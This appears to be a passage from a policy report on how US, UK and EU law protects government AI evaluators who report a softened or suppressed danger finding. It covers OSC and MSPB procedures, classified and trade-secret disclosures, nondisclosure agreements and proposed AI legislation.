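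The rules of proof favor her from that point. She has to show that her disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the reassignment. She can normally do this by showing that her superior knew of the disclosure and acted soon afterward, and three weeks is soon enough. CAISI must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have moved her anyway. The board considers the strength of the agency's reasons, the officials' motive to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who had not blown the whistle. At a center as small as CAISI, there may be no such employees.

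A temporary order could matter more to the evaluator than the final judgment, because it could return her to cyber testing before the developer releases the model. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board to suspend a personnel action for 45 days while OSC investigates. A board member must grant the first request within three working days unless the member finds the suspension inappropriate. Without such an order, the evaluator might wait years. The board reinstated Park Police chief Teresa Chambers in January 2011, more than six years after the Interior Department fired her.

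Success rates are hard to interpret. In recent years the OSC has reported a few hundred favorable outcomes a year against several thousand complaints, but many of those complaints have nothing to do with whistleblowing, and others are weak. At the next stage, the board granted 17 percent of petitions for review in 2024, according to FedSmith's *What Federal Employees Need to Know as MSPB Recusals Undermine Review Process* (2026). That figure covers every kind of case and leaves out most whistleblowers whose cases settle. Still, the odds are probably against an evaluator, even though the rules of proof favor her.

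If she wins, she can get her old job back, along with legal fees and damages, but the word "approaches" will still be in the report. To challenge the rating itself, she can use a separate OSC procedure for disclosures. When the OSC finds a substantial likelihood that a disclosure is correct, it can require the head of the department to investigate and report back, normally within 60 days. The OSC then sends the report, with the employee's comments, to the president and the congressional committees responsible. In her case the Commerce Secretary would be investigating his own department, but he would have to explain the changed word in writing.

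### The Office of Special Counsel in 2026

Congress meant the Special Counsel, who heads the OSC, to be independent, and the statute allows dismissal only for cause. President Trump fired Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger without cause in February 2025. The first acting replacement was the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, whose department generates more of the OSC's complaints than any other, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, followed, so for more than a year a member of the president's cabinet headed an agency that investigates the president's departments.

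The change of leadership affected the OSC's decisions, even though the law stayed the same. Before Dellinger left, he persuaded the MSPB to suspend the dismissal of thousands of probationary employees at the Agriculture Department. The OSC later refused to investigate the mass firings, and a group of former employees sued, according to Democracy Forward, the legal organization that represented them.

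The Senate confirmed a permanent head, Charles Baldis, in August 2026. Baldis had managed the office on Greer's behalf since April 2025, so he has experience but shares responsibility for its recent record. In his statement to the Senate, he promised to defend whistleblowers "without regard to partisan considerations" (Baldis, 2026). It is mildly encouraging that he used to work for Senator Chuck Grassley, a longtime champion of whistleblower laws. But the president could probably dismiss him too after *Trump v. Slaughter*, and a complaint that embarrassed the White House would test his promise.

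Funding is a smaller problem. The OSC requested $31.585 million for fiscal 2027, the same amount it received in each of the previous three years, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. After inflation, that is a cut, but a mild one compared with those at many other agencies.

### The Merit Systems Protection Board in 2026

The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) has gone long periods without enough members to decide appeals from its administrative judges' rulings. It lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and again from March to October 2025, though the judges could still hear cases. According to Mondaq's *MSPB Sees Influx of Appeals Under Trump Administration*, the board received about 12,000 new cases in 2025, up from 5,677 in 2024, while its staff had shrunk from 214 in 2018 to 174. A lawyer for an employees' group told Government Executive (2025) that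 long delays could turn whistleblower protections "into dead letters".

By August 2026, the Merit Systems Protection Board had two members, both Republicans, and one vacant seat, according to FEDmanager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies*. Both members must agree before the board will review an administrative judge's decision, so when either recuses himself, the judge's decision usually becomes final. By April 2026, Henry Kerner, who ran the Office of Special Counsel from 2017 to 2023, had recused himself from more than 100 cases, and James Woodruff had recused himself from about 30.

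This affects whistleblowers more than most employees, because their cases normally pass through the OSC. But Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* reports that, according to a board spokesman, Kerner recuses himself from matters the OSC handled while he was there, and many of the cases came from the backlog. His recusals would probably not deny review to an evaluator who complained in late 2026.

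The evaluator has more cause to worry about the board's independence. In *Harris v. Bessent*, the federal appeals court in Washington held that Congress may not stop the president from removing board members. According to Lawfare, the Justice Department has also argued that the board must follow the legal opinions of the department's Office of Legal Counsel. That office concluded in 2004 that an agency head could lawfully order Medicare's chief actuary to withhold estimates from Congress. If the board had to apply such reasoning, the administration's lawyers could weaken the evaluator's claim before anyone considered her evidence. She could still appeal to a federal court, but that would take longer.

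### Schedule Policy/Career

Agencies can dismiss employees in Schedule Policy/Career at will. These employees cannot take retaliation complaints to the Office of Special Counsel or the Merit Systems Protection Board, because section 2302 excludes jobs that the government exempted as policy-making before the personnel action.

The first list of affected jobs apparently does not include CAISI's testers. The appendix to the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) covers four position descriptions at NIST, all for policy advisers, and does not name CAISI. It also lists many export policy analysts at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

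Schedule Policy/Career could still reach technical staff. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, found epidemiologists and health scientists from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on the first list, and expects later lists to go further. In August, Partnership for Public Service's *Undermining independence and eroding transparency* identified 137 job advertisements indicating that new hires would or might join the category. Some were for electronics engineers and auditors, and many were for jobs not on the June list. The word "may" in an advertisement doesn't prove that an agency reclassified the job, but a tester who takes a government post now has reason to read the terms carefully.

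Employees in the category still have protection on paper. The Office of Personnel Management's *Policy Template* directs agencies to ban the same practices that section 2302 bans, including retaliation for telling Congress or an inspector general about a danger. Under the template, an employee has 15 business days to complain to the agency's general counsel, who appoints an "unbiased agency official" to judge the case. A written decision is due within 60 days of the complaint.

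The personnel office says this arrangement preserves whistleblower protection and changes only who enforces it. Its argument about speed has merit, because an evaluator would get her answer in a quarter of the time the OSC may take just to decide whether she has a case. Agencies may also improve on the template's procedures, since it is only a model.

Critics object mainly to who makes the decision. National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026) argues that a general counsel who reports to the agency head, and may be a presidential appointee, cannot be an independent judge. The employee has no right of appeal. Only the agency head or general counsel may reopen a decision, so they could overturn a ruling in the employee's favor but need not reconsider one against her.

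The template also omits the rules that make section 2302 useful in practice. It doesn't say who bears the burden of proof, so an agency might not have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it had an honest reason for its action. It also has nothing like the 45-day suspension. The Federation of American Scientists' *Everything You Need to Know (and Ask!) About OPM’s New Schedule Policy/Career* suggests that Congress ask whether agencies will keep complaints confidential and whether people who have already lost their jobs can use the procedure.

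The Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* calls the remaining protections "merely symbolic" and recommends letting these employees go straight to federal court, with a jury if they ask for one. "Symbolic" may be too strong for a dispute with a middle manager, which a general counsel might settle fairly, but it seems about right when the secretary or the White House wanted a rating lowered.

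### Other people who test models

| Tester | Main protection | Who decides | Access to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent or probationary CAISI employee | Section 2302 | OSC, then MSPB | Appeal after the MSPB's decision |
| Schedule Policy/Career employee | Agency policy | The employing agency | None under the template |
| NSA employee | Separate intelligence rules | Inspectors general and intelligence officials | No right to sue under those rules |
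| Contractor's employee | Contractor statute | Inspector general investigates, agency head decides | Lawsuit with a jury |

New employees on probation have the same protection against retaliation as permanent staff, but few other rights if an agency fires them. Under an April 2025 executive order, a probationer's job normally ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them serves the public interest, so a manager can get rid of a new evaluator by doing nothing. Section 2302's ban on retaliation covers failures to act, but the motive for not certifying an employee is harder to prove than the motive for firing one.

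Section 2302 does not cover the NSA. Its employees have separate protections, but they cannot sue to enforce them. This is a serious gap because the NSA's director decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers. As the government moves cyber testing from CAISI to the NSA, the testers will have less protection if they object to a rating.

A secondee's protection depends on how they are appointed. A university researcher with a temporary federal appointment is a federal employee and is probably protected by section 2302, but one who stays on the university's payroll and works at CAISI on detail may not be. CAISI could also end a secondment early, and the researcher would have to prove retaliation and find a law that covered it.

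A separate statute, section 4712 of title 41, protects employees of federal contractors and grant recipients who report a substantial and specific danger, or certain kinds of wrongdoing connected with a contract or grant. They can report to Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the official who oversees the contract, among others. The agency's inspector general investigates retaliation complaints, and the agency head decides whether to grant relief. If the agency head denies relief or has not acted within 210 days, the employee can sue the employer in federal court and request a jury trial.

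That is a better route to court than CAISI's own employees have, but it has a gap. The ban covers retaliation even when a government official requested it, unless the request was a binding order within that official's authority. If CAISI used a valid contract power to order a testing company to remove someone from a project, the company might escape liability. Congress could close this gap by requiring the agency to give a reason for such an order that is unrelated to the disclosure.

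### Laws for AI company employees

Legislators have lately paid more attention to whistleblowers inside AI companies. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company is doing about their reports.

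SB 53 does not cover government evaluators, because it imposes duties on developers, and a state could hardly regulate how a federal agency assigns its staff. As a result, an Anthropic employee who warned CAISI about a dangerous model could have protection under SB 53, while a CAISI evaluator who repeated the warning to Congress would have to rely on section 2302.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, violations of law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Complaints would go first to the Labor Department and then, if it took too long, to a federal court. People can sue the government only when Congress clearly allows it, and the bill does not seem to clearly allow suits against federal agencies. At most, it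 would help testers who work for a private contractor.

Under the bill, employees may report a failure to respond to an AI danger without proving gross mismanagement. Government evaluators lack this protection, but Congress could add the same words to section 2302. An evaluator could then complain that officials had ignored a finding, even if nobody had edited it. The provision would need some limit, or every lost argument about a model's release could become a legal claim. It might cover only cases where officials never answered the finding in writing.

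### The British law

An evaluator at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) would rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which covers most civil servants. She would need to reasonably believe that her disclosure was in the public interest and tended to show a listed problem, such as danger to someone's health or safety or a breach of a legal obligation. The list also includes deliberately concealing information about such a problem, which fits a suppressed test result better than the American censorship provision does, though she would still have to show that the model was likely to endanger someone.

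A British evaluator could safely report to her employer, but she would have to meet more conditions to report to a member of Parliament. MPs are on an official list of outsiders who may receive disclosures, but only on subjects that the list assigns to regulators. AI testing is not a listed subject, so she would have to connect the danger to one that is, such as public safety. She would also have to believe that her information was substantially true. An American evaluator who takes unclassified information to Congress has fewer conditions to meet.

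If AISI reassigned her, she could take the department to an employment tribunal, where it would have to show why it did so. Compensation has no upper limit. Someone who is dismissed, though not someone who is reassigned, can also ask for an urgent order to keep their salary paid until the hearing. The Act does not cover employees of the intelligence agencies, just as section 2302 does not cover NSA staff. That could matter for AISI, which works closely with the cyber security arm of GCHQ.

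The Act has helped a civil servant in a politically sensitive case. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, gave the BBC information about the chaotic evacuation of Kabul. She lost her security clearance and then her job. In February 2025, about three years after her disclosure, a tribunal ruled that the department had unfairly dismissed her.

British civil servants can also complain before anyone retaliates against them. The Civil Service Code forbids them to ignore "inconvenient facts" when they give advice or make decisions. An official who thinks a superior is asking them to break the Code can complain inside the department and then to the independent Civil Service Commission. The Commission can only make recommendations, but the evaluator could start this process as soon as her superior told her to write "approaches".

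## How can an evaluator report a danger that is classified or a trade secret?

The evaluator who told a congressional office about her softened rating revealed nothing classified and no company secrets. Many testers will have to reveal one or the other to explain a danger. Under Executive Order 14409 the government's main test of models' cyber abilities is classified, and developers provide unreleased models on condition that officials keep what they learn confidential. A tester can still report a danger, but to far fewer people, and she could be fired or prosecuted for telling the wrong person.

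### Who may hear a classified finding?

Suppose the evaluator still works at CAISI but has a security clearance and helps with the NSA's test. The model succeeds on 12 of 20 tasks, the NSA classifies the result, and a superior changes "passes" to "approaches" in the version for other agencies. Her protection depends on whom she tells and would be different if she worked for the NSA.

| Recipient | CAISI employee | NSA employee |
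|---|---|---|
| Own department's inspector general | Protected | Protected |
| Office of Special Counsel | Protected | Not a listed recipient |
| Intelligence community's inspector general | May report, but protection is uncertain | Protected |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Doubtful if the NSA classified the result | Protected if the report is lawful |
| Reporter | Not protected | Not protected |

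The main whistleblower law, section 2302 (*Prohibited personnel practices* in the U.S. Code), protects CAISI staff who make classified reports to an inspector general (IG) or the Office of Special Counsel. The Commerce IG is therefore an evaluator's safest choice, provided she follows the rules for handling classified material.

A report to Congress is riskier. Section 2302 protects a classified report to Congress only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and the report does not reveal intelligence sources and methods. The NSA is an intelligence agency, so its results fail the first condition. The evaluator could still cite the section's general sentence about employees who inform Congress, but the specific conditions on classified reports would count against her. If the Commerce Secretary had classified the same score, the evaluator could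 probably have taken it to Congress safely. Congress could close this gap by protecting any classified report to a cleared committee, whichever agency classified the information.

The intelligence community has its own IG, who covers programs under the Director of National Intelligence, the official who oversees the US intelligence agencies. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* section lets this IG hear complaints "from any person", including someone at CAISI. Since 2024, properly reporting classified information to this IG has not counted as a breach of a nondisclosure agreement, even if the person lacked the right clearance. But that section's ban on reprisals covers only intelligence employees, and section 2302 leaves the Director's office out of its definition of an agency. So a CAISI evaluator who went to this IG might not be protected by either law.

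### The urgent-concern procedure

Intelligence staff can report an "urgent concern" to Congress through a formal process. The process is also open to employees of an intelligence agency's contractors and people on detail to the agency, so a CAISI evaluator could use it only while on detail to an agency such as the NSA. The U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* section lets NSA staff complain to the inspector general of either the Defense Department or the intelligence community.

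The evaluator puts her complaint in writing and confirms that she wants Congress to have it. The inspector general (IG) then has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The IG sends it to the head of the agency, or to the Director of National Intelligence if the intelligence community's IG is handling the case. That official has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees and may add comments.

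If everyone meets the deadlines, the committees receive the complaint within 21 days, inside the 30-day testing window. But the 14-day period begins only when the evaluator confirms her intention. Before a 2024 amendment, it began when the IG received the complaint, and ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* gives that older rule. An evaluator who relied on it could lose days without knowing, so she should confirm her intention in her first letter.

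Her complaint must also qualify as an urgent concern, which includes a serious problem, abuse or deficiency in the running of an "intelligence activity", but not a difference of opinion about public policy. It is unclear whether testing a company's model is an intelligence activity, even when the NSA does it. A superior who softened a rating might also call the dispute a policy disagreement. She would have a stronger case if officials had given Congress the softened rating, because a false statement to Congress about a material fact can be an urgent concern, though it too must relate to an intelligence activity.

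If the IG does not find the evaluator's complaint credible, she may approach the intelligence committees herself. She must first notify the agency head through the IG, then get and follow the agency head's directions for contacting the committees securely. The law sets no deadline for giving those directions, and no court can review what the agency head or the IG does. In the meantime, she may tell the committees that she has filed a complaint and when she filed it, so they can start asking for it.

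### Two complaints that reached Congress late

In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president for help that could benefit Trump's re-election. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence. Maguire did not forward it to Congress within seven days. The Justice Department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) supported him, concluding that a president's call with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority.

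Atkinson told the intelligence committees in September that a complaint existed, without revealing what it alleged. Under growing pressure, the administration gave Congress the complaint about two weeks later, and the House impeached Trump that December. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. The Director's office now disputes the whole episode, and in ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*, Director Gabbard accused Atkinson of putting politics above the truth.

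Atkinson's motives are disputed, but the case showed that a superior could stop a complaint by disputing its legal category. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress in 2022 gave inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

That change did not prevent a longer delay over a complaint about Gabbard herself. An intelligence employee filed it in May 2025, and congressional leaders did not get access until February 2026. According to Newsday, the acting inspector general had found the allegation that Gabbard distributed classified information along political lines not credible, and could not assess another about her general counsel's office. The employee could still take the complaint to Congress, but needed Gabbard's instructions on how to do so securely.

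The two sides disagree about why this took so long. *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (Klepper, 2026) reports that the employee's lawyer accused Gabbard of withholding the complaint and that her office denied it. Christopher Fox, who became IG that October, blamed the complaint's complexity, a government shutdown and the change of IG, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. Gabbard said her acting general counsel had never told her she owed the employee directions. In a letter dated February 24, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees wrote that they understood she still had not given those directions (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026).

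The delay may have been innocent, and the acting IG's finding suggests that at least part of the complaint was weak. But the procedure required directions from the person accused before anything could reach Congress securely, and it set no deadline for them. An evaluator worried about a model due for release in three weeks could not wait nine months. Congress could require the directions within a few days and let the IG issue them if the agency's head does not.

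### Retaliation through a security clearance

NSA staff get their protection from the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* section. Its wording is broader than section 2302's in two respects. It covers reports of "mismanagement", where section 2302 requires "gross mismanagement", and it expressly covers reports employees make as part of their normal duties. But Congress left enforcement to the president.

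A superior may be able to stop a tester's work without dismissing her, by having her clearance revoked. Without it, she can't enter the test room or read her own results, and the agency can then remove her for no longer meeting a condition of the job. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board may not review the reasons for denying a clearance. The board can check whether the agency followed its procedures, but not whether the stated security concern was genuine.

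Congress responded in 2014 with section 3341(j) of title 50, a separate ban on using security clearances to retaliate against employees. It covers the whole executive branch, including CAISI. An employee who loses a clearance can appeal within the agency and then ask for review by a panel of inspectors general, which can recommend a remedy but not order one. Neither this ban nor the one for intelligence staff applies if the agency head dismisses the employee under certain national-security powers and notifies the intelligence committees within 30 days.

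These rules leave a cleared tester with less job security than she had in the earlier example, where CAISI would have needed clear and convincing evidence to justify moving her. They also give agencies a reason to hire testers who have other work to return to, though such people may have closer ties to the companies they test.

### Company secrets

An unclassified finding may still contain a developer's secrets, such as how its safeguards work. The Trade Secrets Act (*Disclosure of confidential information generally* in the U.S. Code) makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal such information "to any extent not authorized by law". The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee must be fired. The Act covers information about a company's "processes, operations, style of work", which is broad enough that a prosecutor might apply it to a test score. It also applies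 to some company employees assigned to a federal agency.

Giving the secret to the Commerce IG should be safe, because the law entitles the IG to the department's records. Giving it to Congress is again less certain to be safe. Section 2302 bars retaliation against an evaluator who sends Congress an unclassified report of a danger, even if the report contains trade secrets, but it does not protect her from prosecution. She would have to argue that her general right to inform Congress makes the disclosure "authorized by law". The Trade Secrets Act, unlike the neighboring statute on bank examiners, has no express exception for disclosures that Congress or an authorized committee directs. Her argument would be stronger if a committee formally asked for the information first.

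A separate immunity in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter is more explicit but narrower. Under it, nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". This should help a contractor's employee if a developer threatens to sue. It may also protect against prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act, though the provision does not name that Act.

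The words "violation of law" exclude much of what an evaluator would want to report. No general federal law forbids a company from releasing a model that can break into a defended network, so a finding that a model passes the danger threshold does not by itself suggest a violation. The evaluator might have a better claim if the result contradicted what the developer had told the public, since California's SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Congress could extend the immunity to confidential reports of a "substantial and specific danger," a phrase whistleblower law already uses.

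### What a nondisclosure agreement can forbid

Developers' nondisclosure agreements may seem to restrict a tester more than they do. Section 2302 prohibits agencies from enforcing any nondisclosure policy or agreement against an employee unless it contains a set statement that preserves the right to communicate with Congress, report to an IG or the Office of Special Counsel, and use other whistleblower protections. The agreement also can't restrict reports to any of these three about a substantial and specific danger. CAISI can promise a developer confidentiality, but it can't use that promise to stop an evaluator from going to the IG.

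The Supreme Court also helped evaluators in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), which involved an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights. Whistleblower law does not protect public disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law", but the Court held that an agency's own regulation does not count as such a law. CAISI's own confidentiality rules would not count either, though the Trade Secrets Act might.

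Section 2302 does not apply to the NSA. A separate statute in the U.S. Code requires agreements about classified information to allow disclosures to Congress. Wagner reported in *Watchdog* (2026) that a watchdog found the NSA's nondisclosure agreements did not comply with whistleblower law. Wagner added that the agency routinely failed to teach workers their rights. A tester who has signed such an agreement may reasonably believe that she can't tell anyone, so she may stay silent even if the agency never enforces it.

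In 2026, the administration considered requiring all federal employees to sign these nondisclosure agreements or risk dismissal (Bogardus, 2026, *Democrats call on Trump admin to drop gag order on federal workers*). In November, members of Congress introduced a bill to block funding for the plan (Wagner, 2026, *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*). The administration retreated from it in early December (Walker, 2026, *Trump Admin Retreats From Plan to Require Federal Workers to Sign NDAs*).

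Outsiders cannot check what the current AI testing agreements require of individual testers, though publishing the confidentiality terms would reveal nothing about any model. The order printed in the Federal Register allows "insider-risk" and nondisclosure requirements as conditions of access but defines neither. Insider-risk rules could mean sensible precautions against theft, or close monitoring of whom testers talk to. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the White House would not say who had seen the unpublished testing framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right has asked for the framework's publication.

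### Does secrecy require silence?

Governments have good reason to keep some findings secret, since a published result can help attackers. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors. Every additional reader adds some risk. Developers whose secrets leaked might also stop volunteering their models, leaving the government with no findings.

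These arguments support choosing the recipients carefully, and telling a cleared overseer is very different from publishing. In a 1998 report on an earlier whistleblower bill, the Senate Intelligence Committee explained that disclosure to Congress meant disclosure to a member or cleared staff of the committee responsible for the agency. An overseer also rarely needs the dangerous details. To judge whether a superior softened the evaluator's finding, a committee needs the score, the threshold, both versions of the sentence and the reason for the change. The testers could keep the method in a separate annex with fewer readers.

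Finding overseers who can judge what they read is harder. The intelligence committees have cleared staff, but probably few who could tell a sound cyber test from a flawed one. The committees that oversee NIST know more about its work but are less used to handling classified results. Extreme secrecy further reduces the number of people who can be told. According to KRDO, Fox wrote that officials would ordinarily describe the intelligence report behind the Gabbard complaint only orally, to eight congressional leaders. Leaders who only heard a briefing could hardly check whether five of the model's 12 successes were genuine.

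The Federation of American Scientists has suggested that federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and technical staff, could check the government's classified tests. Congress could ask the same centers for help with a disputed finding. But many of them depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so a congressional committee would also want at least one or two cleared experts on its own staff.

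## What has been proposed for AI inspectors, and how would the safeguards work together?

Most current proposals for government AI testing would bring the head of the testing body closer to senior officials. Hardly any address what happens when an evaluator disagrees with that person. The most detailed dissent procedure is in a paper about a hypothetical government AI project.

### The bills in Congress

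In late June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The bill would write CAISI into law, rename it again as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year for it. The director could send assessments "directly" to the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and would take part in any White House process on AI policy.

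That might have helped when the White House first responded to the concerns about Fable and Mythos without anyone from CAISI. But because the line ends inside the White House, the director could use it to take a finding past NIST and the Commerce Department but not past the president's own staff. Only the director can use the line, so it would not be available to an evaluator whose director had softened her finding.

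Under the bill, the director could publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", which would formally reverse the June 2026 order to stop publishing. But the commerce secretary would choose the director, acting through the head of NIST, and nothing in the bill limits dismissal, so the White House could probably still stop a report informally. The secretary, rather than the director, would report to Congress once a year on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and on any new capabilities that might affect national security. Congress could therefore receive a finding months after it was made, as described by the secretary.

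Under another clause, CAISI would need developers' consent to publish information they hand over, and no government could use that information to regulate them. The clause doesn't mention confidential reports to Congress, so it probably would not block such reports, though a developer might argue that a test score counts as its information.

The June text does not address dissent, retaliation or dismissal, so evaluators would have only the protections of ordinary civil service law. None of the amendments the committee listed would add to those protections. The ones it accepted concern standards for AI agents, research on explaining models' behavior, and trends in automated AI research.

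The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is more ambitious. According to Transformer, it would authorize $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would also license private auditors. Developers would have to hire one but would not have to follow its recommendations. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the auditors would send their audits to CAISI.

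Moving CAISI out of NIST would remove one manager who can change a finding, but it would also remove the measurement agency between the testers and the commerce secretary, so it could make the testers either more or less independent. The private auditors look more useful. If an auditor has written that a model exceeds a danger threshold, a CAISI superior who wants to say it only "approaches" the threshold would have to explain away the auditor's report as well as the testers' finding. But the report and the finding would end up in the same office, and the published accounts of the draft describe no dissent procedure or protection for CAISI's own staff.

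In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers would also send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These duties would give the department more information but would not help that information reach anyone outside it.

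Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Stanton expects them to take up AI legislation even if the White House responds coolly (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has already outlined six principles for it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Whoever redrafts these bills could add a dissent procedure with very little extra work.

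### Plans from think tanks and companies

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. It considers the center's autonomy more important than its size, and recommends giving it a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would go further and have the director report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet member. Both plans would protect company whistleblowers, but neither includes a procedure for government evaluators who disagree with their superiors.

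OpenAI has proposed eventually making CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and developers would have to disclose the findings and how they responded. This would be a big improvement on a system in which nobody publishes anything. But the proposal would also let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. An inspector's superior who wanted to help the developer could then keep asking for more tests until the deadline passed. Congress could prevent that by requiring CAISI to publish whatever results it had by the deadline.

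Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, comes closest to giving inspectors a duty to speak up. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would have government examiners test models and inspect developers' safety practices. Examiners would have to report immediately any imminent risk of severe harm that existing rules did not cover, and such a report could justify an emergency order. A marked difference between two examinations would trigger a review. ARI also wants the law to protect whistleblowers who disclose violations, but it does not specify whether that includes examiners, or what an examiner should do if a superior disputes the risk.

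ARI's allies have not prioritized this protection either. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders to require independent evaluations, but mentioned whistleblower protection only in a list of further measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

Nguyen and colleagues, whose plan the Council on Foreign Relations published, focus instead on who funds and runs the testing. Neutral sources would fund safety standards, industry would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service would run the tests. The plan also includes conflict-of-interest rules so that evaluators don't treat the job as a step toward working for a developer. These measures protect findings from interference by companies but do little to protect them from a minister, and the plan has no dissent procedure.

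In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory third-party testing and a government power to block unsafe models, with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He did not specify those measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he listed five principles for legislation, including evaluators who work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. None of the five headings concerns pressure on testers inside government.

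The policy writer Anton Leicht argues for hiring embedded evaluators from independent organizations, partly to put a layer between political officials and the people with deep access to companies. No government superior could edit the original finding if a private organization had written it. But under this plan the evaluators would alert the government by calling an official, who might do nothing and keep no record of the call. Leicht also worries that evaluators who spend their days with a developer's staff will come to sympathize with them, and calls this an open problem.

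### A dissent procedure for a government AI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all intellectual tasks. The staff in this scenario build models instead of inspecting other people's, but they have the same problem as inspectors because they would see a danger before their leaders did.

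The paper proposes a dissent channel that has to resolve disputes, not just pass them on. A panel, perhaps drawn from the project's internal auditors, would hear each case, and the dissenter could appeal. A stand-in could present the case so that the dissenter stays anonymous. Contractors could use the channel too. The proposal is modeled on the NRC's differing professional opinion process, but two months before the paper appeared, the NRC had told Congress that it planned to abolish the appeal in that process.

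For urgent dangers, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from CRITIC, a US government system for sending urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The version described in a 1979 account sent each message to every recipient at once, so no intermediate official could hold it back from the others.

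Any worried member of the technical staff could also briefly halt a training run. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. A CAISI inspector could not have this power, because the models belong to someone else.

The paper also notes that whistleblower law may not cover the use of a dissent channel, a question the Office of Special Counsel has described as "untested." Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress could settle this by listing dissent filings among protected disclosures.

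| Proposal | Reporting line | Staff dissent | Protection for government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Director to the White House, secretary to Congress once a year | None | None added |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Private auditors to CAISI | None described | None described |
| IFP | CAISI to a senior White House or cabinet-level official | None among its recommendations | None among its recommendations |
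| OpenAI | Director to a cabinet-level official | None | None |
| ARI | Examiners report imminent severe risks at once | Review when two examinations differ | Unclear whether examiners count as whistleblowers |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Separate versions for the public, the developer and cleared officials | None | None against superiors |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Urgent alerts to leaders, auditors and risk monitors | Panel, stand-in and appeal | Whistleblower law extended to dissent filings |

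### The EU's qualified alert

The European Union already lets outside scientists formally warn regulators about AI models. The AI Act created a scientific panel of experts whom the European Commission selects and who must be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel can send the EU AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the criteria for "systemic risk", a category that brings heavier duties for the developer.

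The alert has to give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the developer. After informing a board of representatives from the member states, the Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, but it isn't required to act.

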